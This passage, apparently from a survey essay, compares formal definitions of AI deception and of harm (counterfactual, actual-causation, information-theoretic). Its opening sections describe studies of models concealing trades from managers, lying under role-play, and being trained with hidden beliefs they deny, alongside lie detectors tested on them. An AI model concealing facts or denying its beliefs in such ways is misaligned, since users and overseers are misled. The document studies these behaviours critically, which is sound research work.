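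*AgentDecept* makes no claim about intent, and it does not count honest uncertainty, open refusals or reliance on a corrupted tool result as deception. But reliance on a corrupted result is exempt only if the model had no reason to recognise the corruption, and an omission counts as concealment only if the model knew the missing fact. Both rules depend on what the model knew, which is easier to establish because the log shows which results the agent received.

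Some kinds of deception cannot be measured by their effects. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) separates behavioural deception from strategic deception, which requires a goal, and classes misleading commitments about the future only as strategic. This makes sense because a promise is insincere when the speaker does not mean to keep it, whatever the listener believes.

Researchers can also mistake error for strategy. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare studies of AI scheming with the ape-language research of the 1970s, when enthusiastic scientists interpreted apes' signs as sentences. In one study they discuss, models played chess against a strong program, and an unexpected move counted as a "hack" because it might be meant to confuse the opponent, a criterion that a bad move would also meet. In another study, a model playing a company assistant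 did not mention a questionable request when auditors asked about unethical ones. The researchers called this spontaneous deception, but the model may not have considered the request unethical.

### Effect is not mechanism

Shkolnikov's coin-flip system has no motive for its denials, but each one can fool a manager as thoroughly as a denial from a scheming trader. Weighting the coins would make the denials more common without giving the system a motive.

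Shkolnikov describes four ways in which researchers read too much into misleading outputs, and tested each on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

**Deferred commitment** means treating a later report as proof of an earlier choice. Shkolnikov asked models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same transcript, so the model was in the same state and could not have made a different choice in each run. When asked later, the models gave answers spread across all ten options. When the prompt stated the secret choice, they put about 99.9% of the probability on it. A model that names 3 and later 7 may never have chosen a number, so it has not necessarily lied or changed its mind.

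**Selection misattribution** means assuming that a model preferred whatever it produced. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word and usually pick one at random according to those probabilities. Shkolnikov gave Gemma and Qwen a 20-line equipment log and asked yes/no questions about it. The usual method left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases about one answer in five was false, and false answers occurred even when the true one had the higher probability. The user is misinformed whether the model preferred the false answer or it was picked by chance, but a developer could fix the second error by changing how the system picks words.

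**Utility misattribution** means assuming that a model favours a falsehood because the model gains from misleading someone. The test in which a manager already knew about an insider tip addresses this, and both models concealed less when concealment could not mislead. Shkolnikov also tested payoffs by telling the model that its objective was to maximise returns, then making concealment either protect or forfeit the profits. A model pursuing that objective should conceal less when concealment forfeits the profits, but the stated objective increased Gemma's preference for concealment in both cases, by 12 percentage points when concealment protected the profits and by 3 points when it forfeited them. For Qwen the increases were 9 and 4 points. However, the models did not reliably pass checks that they had understood the payoffs, so the test does not settle whether payoffs matter.

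**Emergence misattribution** means assuming that a model devised a deceptive strategy when the prompt or training data supplied it. Shkolnikov compared prompts that gave a motive for concealment with prompts that also spelled out how to conceal. Spelling out the method raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. A motive alone did not lead the models to the same strategy, though this does not show that they could never devise a deceptive strategy themselves.

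### Reading a model's beliefs

The functional definition and the causal-game definition both depend on what the speaker believes. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind show how easily a prompt can change those beliefs. They told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, and found it very hard to talk Gemini out of the idea. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, so "I am Qwen" was not a lie.

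MASK, an honesty benchmark, gave a different result. One of its prompts casts the model as a guard hiding a security breach from the US President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its own posture and expression. When told to stop role-playing after MASK prompts, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini. The two cases would look alike in a transcript that recorded only the false statements.

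Smith and colleagues explain that we can often infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour because we know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, we are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. In an ordinary conversation its only actions are statements, so when two statements conflict, it is unclear which reflects its belief. Agents that operate software give better evidence of their beliefs, because their actions can contradict their words.

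*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as saying something one believes to be false. Under this definition, a model trained to call the sky green may not be lying, because it may have come to believe the claim or may be repeating the words as a reflex. The paper examines seven families of models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours, and finds limited evidence that the models held beliefs that contradicted their supposed lies.

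They then trained their own models, one of which treated every user as female but denied knowing the user's gender. When a user asked it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it chose feminine word forms, revealing its belief that the user was female.

Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on models prompted to lie, and then on their trained models. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, where guessing gives 0.5. Median scores fell from 0.81–0.85 on the prompted models to 0.50–0.65 on the trained ones for the three detectors that use a model's internal activity or answer probabilities. The fourth, a model that reads the written reasoning, reached 0.82, but the researchers had discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, which favours this detector.

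Proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can test lie detectors only on lies they can already expose in some other way.

Measuring the listener's beliefs avoids this problem if the listener is a person who can answer questions about what they think, but not if the listener is another language model, as in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiments.

### Where the definitions disagree

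The definitions give different verdicts on several cases:

| Case | Causal-game definition | Functional definition | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adviser sincerely repeats an error in its records | Not deception | Not deception | Deception |
| A seller makes a sale by hiding the flooding among minor truths | Deception | Deception | Not deception |
| A car dealer profits by leaving a customer's existing mistake uncorrected | Deception | Deception, if silence counts as a signal | Not deception |
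| The coin-flip system trades, denies it, and the manager believes the denial | Not deception | Unclear, since the system may have no beliefs | Deception |

A limit on misleading effects would protect users regardless of the system's intentions, and testers could check it without knowing those intentions. But any system that is ever mistaken would exceed a limit of zero, so the specification would have to tolerate some errors. A system that misleads users in 2% of conversations would pass a 5% limit even if all of those cases were deliberate lies at decisive moments.

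A ban on intentional deception would cover those lies but not honest mistakes. However, current detectors cannot show with confidence that a system complies. Testers could combine tests of effect and intention by finding conversations that left users with false beliefs, then rerunning them with a user who already knows the truth. If the system stops making the false statement, that is evidence that it made the statement in order to mislead.

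## Harm as a comparison with a default action: counterfactual harm

Harm is a broader idea than deception, since an AI that prescribes drugs can kill a patient without misleading anyone. The definition most widely accepted by philosophers is the counterfactual comparative account, which says that an action harms a person if, on balance, she would have been better off had the agent not performed it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) expresses this account as a formula using structural causal models.

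The formula differs from the philosophers' definition in one way, by taking a default action as an outside input. The philosophers' wording suggests a comparison with doing nothing, but people often compare with something else. For example, they judge a new medicine against a placebo and a negligent doctor against standard practice.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Suppose a disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%, who turn out to be allergic to it. Under both treatments, 80% of patients survive.

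Richens and colleagues model the patients with three independent traits. Half of them are robust, meaning that they recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient on treatment 1 dies only if he is resistant and not robust. A patient on treatment 2 dies only if he is allergic. Multiplying the probabilities gives the share of patients in each group:

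| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survives with or without the treatment | 50% | 40% |
| Survives only with the treatment | 30% | 40% |
| Survives only without the treatment | 0% | 10% |
| Dies either way | 20% | 10% |
| Survival rate with the treatment | 80% | 80% |
| Survival rate without the treatment | 50% | 50% |

According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, but one in ten patients given treatment 2 is killed by it and would otherwise have lived.

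As with models A and B in the earlier drug example, a trial can't reveal this difference, because it produces only the last two rows of the table. The average effect, the risk of death and the expected utility depend only on those rows and are the same for both treatments. Treatment 1 has the same shares as model A, and treatment 2 has shares halfway between those of models A and B.

### Harm, benefit and the difference between them

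Suppose an agent took action a, and the outcome for the patient was y. Let ā be the default action and U the patient's utility. The harm is

Σ P(the outcome would have been y\* under ā, given what happened) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y)),

where the sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default could have produced. In words, we consider what the default might have brought this particular patient, keep only the outcomes that are better than the actual one, and average the improvement. The benefit has the same formula with U(y) − U(y\*) in place of U(y\*) − U(y).

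Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment. If a patient dies after treatment 2, we know that he was allergic, but we don't know whether he was robust. There is a 50% chance that he was, so the harm is 0.5. If a patient dies after treatment 1, he was certainly not robust, so the harm is 0.

The expected harm before treatment is the average harm over the possible outcomes. In this example, it is the probability that a patient dies with the treatment but would have lived without it. The expected benefit is the probability that the patient lives with the treatment but would have died without it. Treatment 1 therefore has an expected benefit of 0.3 and an expected harm of 0, and treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1.

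In both cases the benefit minus the harm is 0.3, which is also the gain in the survival rate. Richens and colleagues prove that this always holds:

expected utility of a − expected utility of ā = expected benefit − expected harm.

For any pair of outcomes y and y\*, at most one of the two maximums is above zero, and subtracting the harm term from the benefit term leaves U(y) − U(y\*). Averaging over all pairs proves the theorem.

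It follows that an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent to harm, because it will accept any amount of harm in exchange for an equal amount of benefit. To change this, Richens and colleagues define a harm-penalised utility,

V = U − λ × harm,

where λ is the agent's harm aversion. An agent with this objective needs 1 + λ units of benefit to make up for each unit of harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7, so the agent chooses treatment 1.

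If treatment 2 is the only treatment available, giving it scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and withholding it scores 0.5. An agent with λ above 3 will therefore withhold it, even though it saves 40 patients in every 100 and kills 10. The formula does not determine λ, so λ is another input that has to be chosen separately.

### Why an objective based on outcomes falls short

A designer might try to avoid counterfactuals by penalising deaths after treatment 2 more than deaths after treatment 1. This stops working if the facts change, for example if a new version of treatment 1 causes the allergic reactions.

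Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They call an action strictly harmful if another available action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available. An agent that maximises the harm-penalised utility never takes a strictly harmful action, whatever the environment. But if an objective depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, as standard machine learning objectives do, some change in the environment will make maximising it strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains afterwards. The theorem requires a default action and two other actions for which the choice of action alone does not determine how well off the person ends up.

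The proof constructs two environments that give each action the same outcome statistics. The more harmful of the two non-default actions in the first environment is the less harmful one in the second. The objective ranks the actions the same way in both environments, so it must be wrong in at least one.

The harm-averse agent avoids this problem only because the theorem assumes it has the true causal model. An agent that had to learn its model from data would face the same difficulty, because no data could distinguish the two environments.

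The definition also differs from ordinary caution. In an example from the paper, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and return the $80.

An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies Alice's investment by 20, so if she would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the certain $10, at any level of risk aversion. It shrinks or cancels the investment instead, because it treats market swings as though it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant, with leaving the investment alone as its default, takes the $10 if λ, the weight on harm, is above about 12. Below that, it also multiplies the investment by 20.

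### A drug dose with less harm

Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a published statistical model of randomised trials, in which the drug's effect on symptoms varies between patients, and set the default dose to zero. The dose with the greatest average improvement is 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg.

Near the dose that is best on average, harm rises steeply while the improvement hardly changes. A dose with 0.2% less improvement halves the expected harm, and one with 2% less reduces it by 90%.

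These proportions are large, but the expected harm itself is small. With the model's parameters, it is only about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. That is why lowering the dose by 2 mg takes a weight as large as 100.

The results also come from a model, not from patients who took the lower doses. The model assumes that part of each patient's random variation is the same at every dose, so that part cancels out when we compare a dose with zero. A model in which this part differed from dose to dose could fit the same trials but would give a higher figure for harm.

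### What a proof of low harm rests on

The figure of 0.1 for treatment 2 depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. With the same trial results, treatment 2 would harm nobody if none of the allergic patients were robust, and 20% of patients if all of them were.

By Tian and Pearl's bounds, the proportion of patients who would survive only without the treatment could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2 for each treatment, given the data.

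Suppose a developer has a machine-checked proof that the expected harm a prescriber causes never exceeds 0.1. If the proof assumes the causal model above, it is valid for treatment 2. But if allergic patients are more likely than others to be robust, the treatment's expected harm is above 0.1, and no trial will reveal the error.

The developer could instead require that the upper limit of the range be low. Richens and colleagues note that tight upper limits can be calculated without knowing the causal model. Proving that the limit is low would need only the outcome statistics, but the limit is 0.2 for both treatments, so it would miss the difference between them that motivated the definition. The limit is more useful when bad outcomes are rare. If 99.9% of patients survive a treatment, at most 0.1% of patients can have died from it who would otherwise have lived.

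The harm of an action depends on the default as well as the causal model. Treatment 1 has a harm of 0 compared with no treatment, but 0.16 compared with treatment 2, because 16% of patients would die on treatment 1 and live on treatment 2. Withholding treatment has a harm of 0.3 compared with treatment 1.

Richens and colleagues consider the dependence on a default action a strength, because a question about harm is incomplete until someone specifies the comparison. A doctor who fails to give the standard treatment harms a patient who dies as a result, whereas a passer-by with no duty of care only fails to benefit the patient. Neither person treats the patient, but treatment is the default only for the doctor. Critics object to this reliance on a default, and to how the account handles preemption, in which a second cause would have produced the same loss.

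The default action has zero harm in every causal model. If the default is no treatment, a prescriber that never treats anyone satisfies any limit on harm while half its patients die, and a proof that it does so would be vacuous. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline, and that being harmless compared with itself does not make it a good choice. That is a fair defence of a measure of harm, but a specification would need a second requirement to rule out the prescriber that never treats.

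### What an outsider can infer about an AI's own estimate

An AI system that predicts the effects of its decisions may have its own estimate of the harm they do, which an overseer would want to know. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an outsider can learn about that estimate by watching the system's decisions and their results.

An outsider who knows the outcome statistics for each of a system's decisions can calculate a range for the system's own estimate of harm, under two assumptions. The first is that the system chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to an internal causal model. The second is that the system is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts those statistics in the environment where the outsider observes it.

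For a yes/no outcome such as survival, this is the range that follows from Tian and Pearl's work. A grounded prescriber that chooses treatment 2 may believe that it harms nobody, or that it harms up to 20% of patients. (The formula printed in the paper bounds a different quantity, the share of patients who survive either way. It would give 0.3 to 0.5, which excludes the correct figure for both treatments.)

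The lower end of the range is above zero only if the treatment does worse on average than the default, so an outsider can prove expected harm only when the average outcomes already show it. The upper end is more useful because it can show that a system's expected harm is small.

Bellot and colleagues find that fairness is harder to infer. Under one definition they consider, a decision is fair if its expected outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. When outcomes are measured from 0 to 1, the range of possible values for the system's own estimate of the difference between these expected outcomes always has a width of 1 and includes zero. The system's behaviour therefore cannot show that it considers its decisions unfair or close to fair.

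These results also require that the outsider can observe what the system is trying to maximise. In a related calculation about which decision a system would prefer, the range widens if the system's goal only correlates with the one the outsider measures. Without an assumption about how the two goals are related, the outsider learns nothing.

### Three treatments ranked in a circle

A different objection concerns choices among three or more options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe a hypothetical tuberculosis clinic. Its patients have latent tuberculosis, which has not yet made them ill. From worst to best, the possible outcomes are death within a year, tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics, tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them. The options lead to these results:

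| Option | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1/6) | Latent tuberculosis (5/6) |
| Strong antibiotics | Resists strong antibiotics (1/2) | Cure with side effects (1/2) |
| Weak antibiotics | Resists weak antibiotics (5/6) | Cure without side effects (1/6) |

Sawant and Stensrud measure counterfactual harm as the probability that a patient does worse on the new option than on the current one. A clinic switches to the new option if benefit is at least as likely as harm.

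Strong antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off than no treatment would, so the clinic adopts them. Weak antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 better off than strong ones would, so the clinic switches again. But weak antibiotics leave between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than no treatment would. Each switch satisfied the rule, yet under the same rule, no treatment is preferable to the weak antibiotics the clinic now uses. The example adapts a known puzzle about dice that beat one another in a cycle.

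Giving extra weight to harm does not fix this rule. If harm counts more than twice as much as benefit, the clinic never adopts strong antibiotics, and a sixth of its patients die within a year.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer a definition they call interventionist harm, under which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility across the population is lower than that of the current treatment. Each treatment has a single expected utility, so the ranking can't be circular, and a trial can estimate that utility without assumptions about counterfactuals.

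The ranking depends on the utilities. If the six outcomes have utilities of 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5, and none is harmful compared with another. If the utilities are 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics rank first and no treatment ranks last. If they are 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses.

A defender of counterfactual harm can answer that the circle comes from counting patients without considering how much each one gains or loses, as Sawant and Stensrud themselves say. The formula by Richens and colleagues weights each gain or loss by its size in utility. By the harm-benefit theorem, benefit then exceeds harm exactly when the new option has the higher expected utility, so a rule that compares harm with benefit can't produce a circle. With utilities of 1 to 6, harm and benefit are equal in all three comparisons.

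A harm-averse agent also can't switch treatments in a circle, even if its default changes each time it adopts a new one. It switches only if the gain in expected utility is at least λ times the expected harm, so a switch that does any harm must also raise expected utility, and a series of such switches can't lead back to the start. If switching from A to B and from B to C are both acceptable, then so is switching directly from A to C, because no patient loses more in the direct switch than the sum of their losses in the two steps. This argument requires a single causal model that covers all three options, and the same λ throughout.

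A defender of counterfactual harm can add that interventionist harm does not distinguish the two treatments in the original example. Neither is harmful by that definition, because both raise survival from 50% to 80%. A supporter of Sawant and Stensrud can reply that no trial could show that treatment 2 kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, and that a doctor could not identify those patients in advance.

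When there are several options and more than two outcomes, their example therefore rules out definitions that only count the people who end up worse off, but not the formula that Richens and colleagues use. The remaining objection is that the formula relies on an untestable causal model. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much it matters that a system's own actions, rather than the disease, cause a death.

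### A harm rate in reinforcement learning

Some people who build learning systems still count harms. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) adds a harm rate to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results over a series of decisions. The harm rate is the probability that a person in a given state does worse under the chosen action than under a reference action. The system learns to maximise the outcome minus β times the harm rate, where β has the same role as λ.

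Their introductory example has four patients, each of whom receives surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but each time it leaves two of the four patients worse off than medication would. Surgery the first time and medication the second gives a total of 29 and lowers the average harm rate from 1/2 to 1/4.

To estimate harm rates from data, Li and colleagues have to assume how strongly a patient's outcomes under the two actions are correlated. Suppose outcome scores average 6 with surgery and 5 with medication, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the two outcomes are unrelated, surgery leaves 24% of patients worse off than medication would. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 16%, and with a perfect correlation it is zero. Because the correlation can't be estimated from data, Li and colleagues recommend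 trying a range of values.

They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four combinations of drugs, one of which served as the reference. Assuming no correlation, the results were:

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments in the original records | 3.35 | 38% |
| Learned without regard to harm | 6.06 | 27% |
| Learned with β = 3 | 5.32 | 12% |
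| Learned with β = 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |

With β = 7, the system's outcome fell by 16% and its harm rate by about three quarters. The results were similar when Li and colleagues assumed correlations of 0.5 and 1. However, the reported harm rate of each comparison policy is identical under all three assumptions, although by their formula it should change with the correlation. Li and colleagues therefore appear to have varied the assumption during training but not during evaluation, so this check does not show how much harm the policies would do if the true correlation were different.

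Li and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the learned policy's harm approaches that of the best policy for the chosen β. This doesn't limit the harm itself, since the best policy for a small β may harm many people. The proof assumes that the estimated harm rates become accurate, which requires the right correlation.

This method gives each action a single score relative to a fixed reference, so it can't produce Sawant and Stensrud's circle. But it still has the weakness that causes the circle, because a patient who does slightly worse adds as much to the harm rate as one who dies. Li and colleagues also define a harm value, which measures the size of the loss, and a specification for a medical system would need to use that instead.

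## Harm as causing welfare to fall below a default: the actual-causation definition

Counterfactual harm measures how much better off a person would have been under a default action, so it is zero when the person would have suffered the same loss anyway. Suppose a military drone has to decide whether to bomb a camp that may belong to rebels, who are about to kill everyone in a nearby refugee camp. The drone bombs the camp, which turns out to be the refugees'. The rebels would have killed the refugees if the drone had done nothing, so they are no worse off than under that default. Most people would still say that the drone harmed them.

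The example comes from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). The paper's definition differs from the counterfactual one by using a theory of actual causation, which concerns whether one particular event caused another, and by measuring harm against a default level of welfare instead of a default action.

### Finding a cause by holding facts fixed

The simplest test of causation is whether the effect would have happened without the cause. This test fails in cases of preemption, in which one cause produces the effect before another can. In an example from the philosopher Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive.

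Beckers and colleagues model this with three equations:

- Batman's heart stops if he has a heart attack.
- The cannonball kills him if it hits him while his heart is still beating.
- He dies if his heart stops or the cannonball kills him.

If we remove the heart attack, the cannonball kills Batman, so he dies either way and the simple test finds no cause. Halpern's theory also lets us hold other variables at their actual values when we remove the heart attack. The cannonball did not kill Batman, and if we hold that fixed, he lives without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death.

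We may hold only real facts fixed. Batman's heart did stop, so we can't suppose it kept beating. He would then die even without the cannonball, so the cannonball did not cause his death.

In general, an event x, rather than an alternative x′, caused an outcome o, rather than o′, if:

- x and o both happened;
- for some set of other variables, possibly empty, replacing x with x′ while holding those variables at their actual values gives o′;
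- x contains no superfluous part.

The answer depends on which variables the model includes. If the only variables are the heart attack, the cannonball and death, we cannot hold fixed what the cannonball failed to do, because the model doesn't represent it. The heart attack and the cannonball are then a cause only together. Beckers and colleagues accept that people can dispute the choice of variables, but argue that with a formal model they can at least see what they are disputing.

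### The definition of harm

An event x harms a person if:

- the actual outcome has a lower utility for that person than the default;
- for some alternative x′, x rather than x′ caused the actual outcome rather than one with a higher utility.

It strictly harms the person if, in addition, x′ would really have left them at least as well off, with nothing held fixed.

If the default is being alive, the heart attack harms Batman. It also strictly harms him, because he would have died without it too, and that outcome is no worse than the actual one. The same reasoning shows that the drone harmed the refugees. If we hold fixed that the rebels did not attack, the refugees would have lived had the drone not bombed them.

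Under the second clause, someone who did as well as anyone could has done no harm, even if the outcome is below the default. For example, surgery may bring only temporary relief from a fatal disease. The patient is still below the default of being alive and healthy, but the surgeon did no harm because no alternative would have been better.

The first clause separates harm from failure to benefit. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Under the counterfactual account, this counts as harm when keeping the clubs is compared with giving them, because Robin would have been better off with them. Beckers and colleagues set the default at having no clubs, and Robin is not below that default, so Batman did not harm him. But if Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs before every season, the default plausibly includes the clubs, and Batman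 did harm him.

Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The causal model and the utilities can be the same in both places, so only the default explains the difference.

The definition needs no special rule for omissions, because not doing something is one possible value of a variable. Suppose an AI system that reads brain scans misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family says the system harmed the patient, because a human would probably have found the tumour. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate than humans overall, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes the same policy could have produced. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default, which their definition does not settle.

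### The car that hits the fence

A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway and is on course to hit it in 8 seconds. The car's designers assume that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car doesn't alert the driver, Bob. It steers into the safety fence, which injures him. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him much more severely.

Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car. The default is that he is unhurt, with utility 1, so his actual utility of 0.5 is below it. For the second clause, we hold fixed that the car did not hit the stationary car, and suppose it had not turned into the fence. Bob is then unhurt, so the turn caused his injury, and the car harmed him.

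Whether the car strictly harmed Bob depends on the options in the model. In the manufacturer's model, the car can either do nothing or steer into the fence. Doing nothing would have led to the worse crash, so the car did not strictly harm Bob, and the manufacturer can argue that its policy was justified. Bob adds a third option, alerting him, and claims he would then have swerved around the stationary car and escaped unhurt. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him.

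A manufacturer could therefore prove that its car never strictly harms a driver, but the proof would fail for the same software in Bob's model. Even with the option added, the verdict depends on whether Bob would have reacted in time, which nobody can now observe.

A ban on all harm would be no easier to apply, because in the two-option model doing nothing also harms Bob, so no choice satisfies the ban. Even a ban on strict harm can be impossible to satisfy. Beckers and colleagues consider a parent forced to choose which of two children will live. If the parent chooses the first child, we can hold that child's survival fixed and switch the choice to the second, in which case both live. The choice therefore strictly harms the parent, and so would choosing the second child.

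### Default welfare or default action

Beckers and colleagues object to default actions because anyone who takes the default action counts as doing no harm. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines, and the drug sets off a very rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The guidelines are an obvious default, and Richens and colleagues mention a standard clinical policy as one, but then the harm is zero. If the default is instead a level of welfare, such as the patient's health before treatment, the doctor harmed the patient. The doctor may not be to blame, because harm in this sense has no moral component and can be caused even by a heart attack.

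Richens and colleagues have a good reply to the preemption objection. They noticed that the cases philosophers raise against the counterfactual account also cause problems for theories of causation, and they offer a more general formula, path-specific harm, which counts only the effects along chosen causal paths. Batman's heart attack affects his survival along two paths. It kills him by stopping his heart, and so prevents the cannonball from killing him. If we count only the first path, he would have lived without the heart attack, so it harmed him.

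Beckers and colleagues concede that this matches their verdict. They object that Richens and colleagues do not explain how to choose the paths, which gives a modeller another way to tailor the result. The definition from Beckers and colleagues considers every set of facts that a modeller could hold fixed, so the modeller doesn't have to choose paths but still has to choose the variables and the default.

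Bellot and colleagues also give a formula for causal harm, but it starts from a baseline decision that turned out well. In preemption cases the baseline decision turns out just as badly, so the formula does not apply.

Path-specific harm does not help with the allergy example because, when the doctor's action is the default action, the two have the same effects along every path. Richens and colleagues could choose no treatment as the default. The doctor would then have harmed the patient, but failing to treat patients would never count as harm.

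A definition based on a default can also miss harms. Suppose an AI system steals half of a rich person's savings, and the default is an ordinary standard of living. The victim is still above the default, so the first clause fails and the theft does not count as harm. Setting the default at the victim's wealth before the theft corrects this, and Beckers and colleagues allow the default to vary with context. But they give no general method for choosing it, and a specification would need a way to choose it in every situation the system might meet.

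### How much harm, and to how many people

A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), extends the definition to measure the amount of harm. The harm is the default utility or the utility of the better alternative, whichever is lower, minus the actual utility. If several alternatives qualify, the largest difference counts. Suppose a restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is $20, and Alice has only $5 in cash. If Alice tips $5, she does the waiter no harm, because she could not have given more. If she tips $1, the harm equals the value of $4.

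They apply this to the two treatments that Richens and colleagues compare. Each death that treatment 2 causes preempts whatever the disease would have done, so all of them count. Treatment 1 kills nobody, but it now counts as harming the patients who die on it and would have lived on treatment 2. With survival as the default, and allergy, resistance and robustness independent as before, the shares of patients harmed are:

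| | Counterfactual harm, compared with no treatment | Actual-causation harm, with survival as the default |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 20% |
| No treatment | 0% | 46% |

The 46% are the patients who would die untreated and whom at least one of the treatments would have saved. Under this definition, a prescriber can't avoid causing harm by refusing to treat anyone. But no other option is harmless either, so a specification would have to set a limit on harm above zero or require the least harmful choice.

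The 16% still depends on an untestable assumption. If the 20% of patients who die on treatment 1 were the same 20% who are allergic to treatment 2, treatment 1 would harm nobody. If the two groups did not overlap, it would harm 20%. The figure for treatment 2 requires knowing only that the treatment itself kills the patients who die on it.

The default also affects decisions under risk. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, while surgery usually brings a full cure but carries a small risk of death. If the default is full health, surgery does less expected harm than medication. If the patient has lived with the medication for years and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm, so a system that minimises harm would keep prescribing it.

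Adding up harm across people raises further problems. In one example, five patients will die without organ transplants, and the organs of a healthy passer-by, Billy, could save them all. Beckers and colleagues say that if the default for everyone is to continue in their current state of health, killing Billy harms him and sparing him harms nobody. This works only if a patient's default includes dying of the illness, because if the default is staying alive, sparing Billy harms five people. They also suggest a penalty for policies that concentrate harm on an identifiable group, even a group of one.

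Their treatment of small risks is harder to accept in a specification. Suppose a driverless car has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip at the speed limit, and half that at 80% of the limit. Minimising expected harm favours the slower speed if death is bad enough, but people prefer cars that drive at the limit. Beckers and colleagues match this preference by weighting probabilities as people do, which here means treating the risk as zero. They suspect that the preference partly reflects a reasonable acceptance of familiar risks. Over a billion trips, though, the faster cars would have about 500 more fatal crashes, and the weighted measure would count none of them.

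### The cost of deciding harm

Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an event harmed someone is DP-complete. Problems in DP require showing that one thing exists and that another does not. Deciding harm requires finding an alternative and a set of facts to hold fixed, and checking that no part of the cause is superfluous. DP-complete problems are at least as hard as any in NP, so the time needed probably grows exponentially with the number of variables. Calculating the amount of harm is also intractable in general.

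They expect the difficulty of computing harm to matter little in practice. Most models of harm will have few variables with few values, so a computer can try every combination, and large policy decisions often involve many people in similar situations. The problem also becomes easy if the simple but-for test is good enough, because there is no need to search for facts to hold fixed.

These reasons are convincing for a court case or a choice between treatments. They apply less well to an AI agent working on the open internet, where a realistic model could have thousands of variables. A proof would also have to cover every situation the system could meet, not just one that has already happened.

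### Whether harm can ever be fully specified

Bradley concluded that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" that philosophers should replace with better-behaved notions. Young (2025) goes further in *What is Harm?* and argues that nobody can specify harm completely for any system in which harm is defined externally to the specification.

The argument uses information theory. Let O be the true verdict on whether an act is harmful and I the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the verdict is before we consult the specification. If half of all acts are harmful, it is 1 bit. The mutual information I(O;I) is the number of bits that the specification provides about the verdict. Young's theorem is

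I(O;I) < H(O),

so some uncertainty always remains. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, states the condition as H(O) > 0 and derives the result from the data processing inequality, which says that processing a signal can't add information about its source.

But that inequality shows only that I(O;I) is at most H(O). The two are equal whenever the specification determines the verdict. For example, if O is a fair coin toss and I is an exact record of it, both are 1 bit. The strict inequality therefore depends on the assumption that harm is external, meaning that no specification determines it. Someone who believes that a good enough definition could settle every case will reject this assumption, and the theorem gives them no reason to accept it. The assumption is plausible because the verdicts above depend so much on disputed defaults,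 but the theorem adds little to that evidence.

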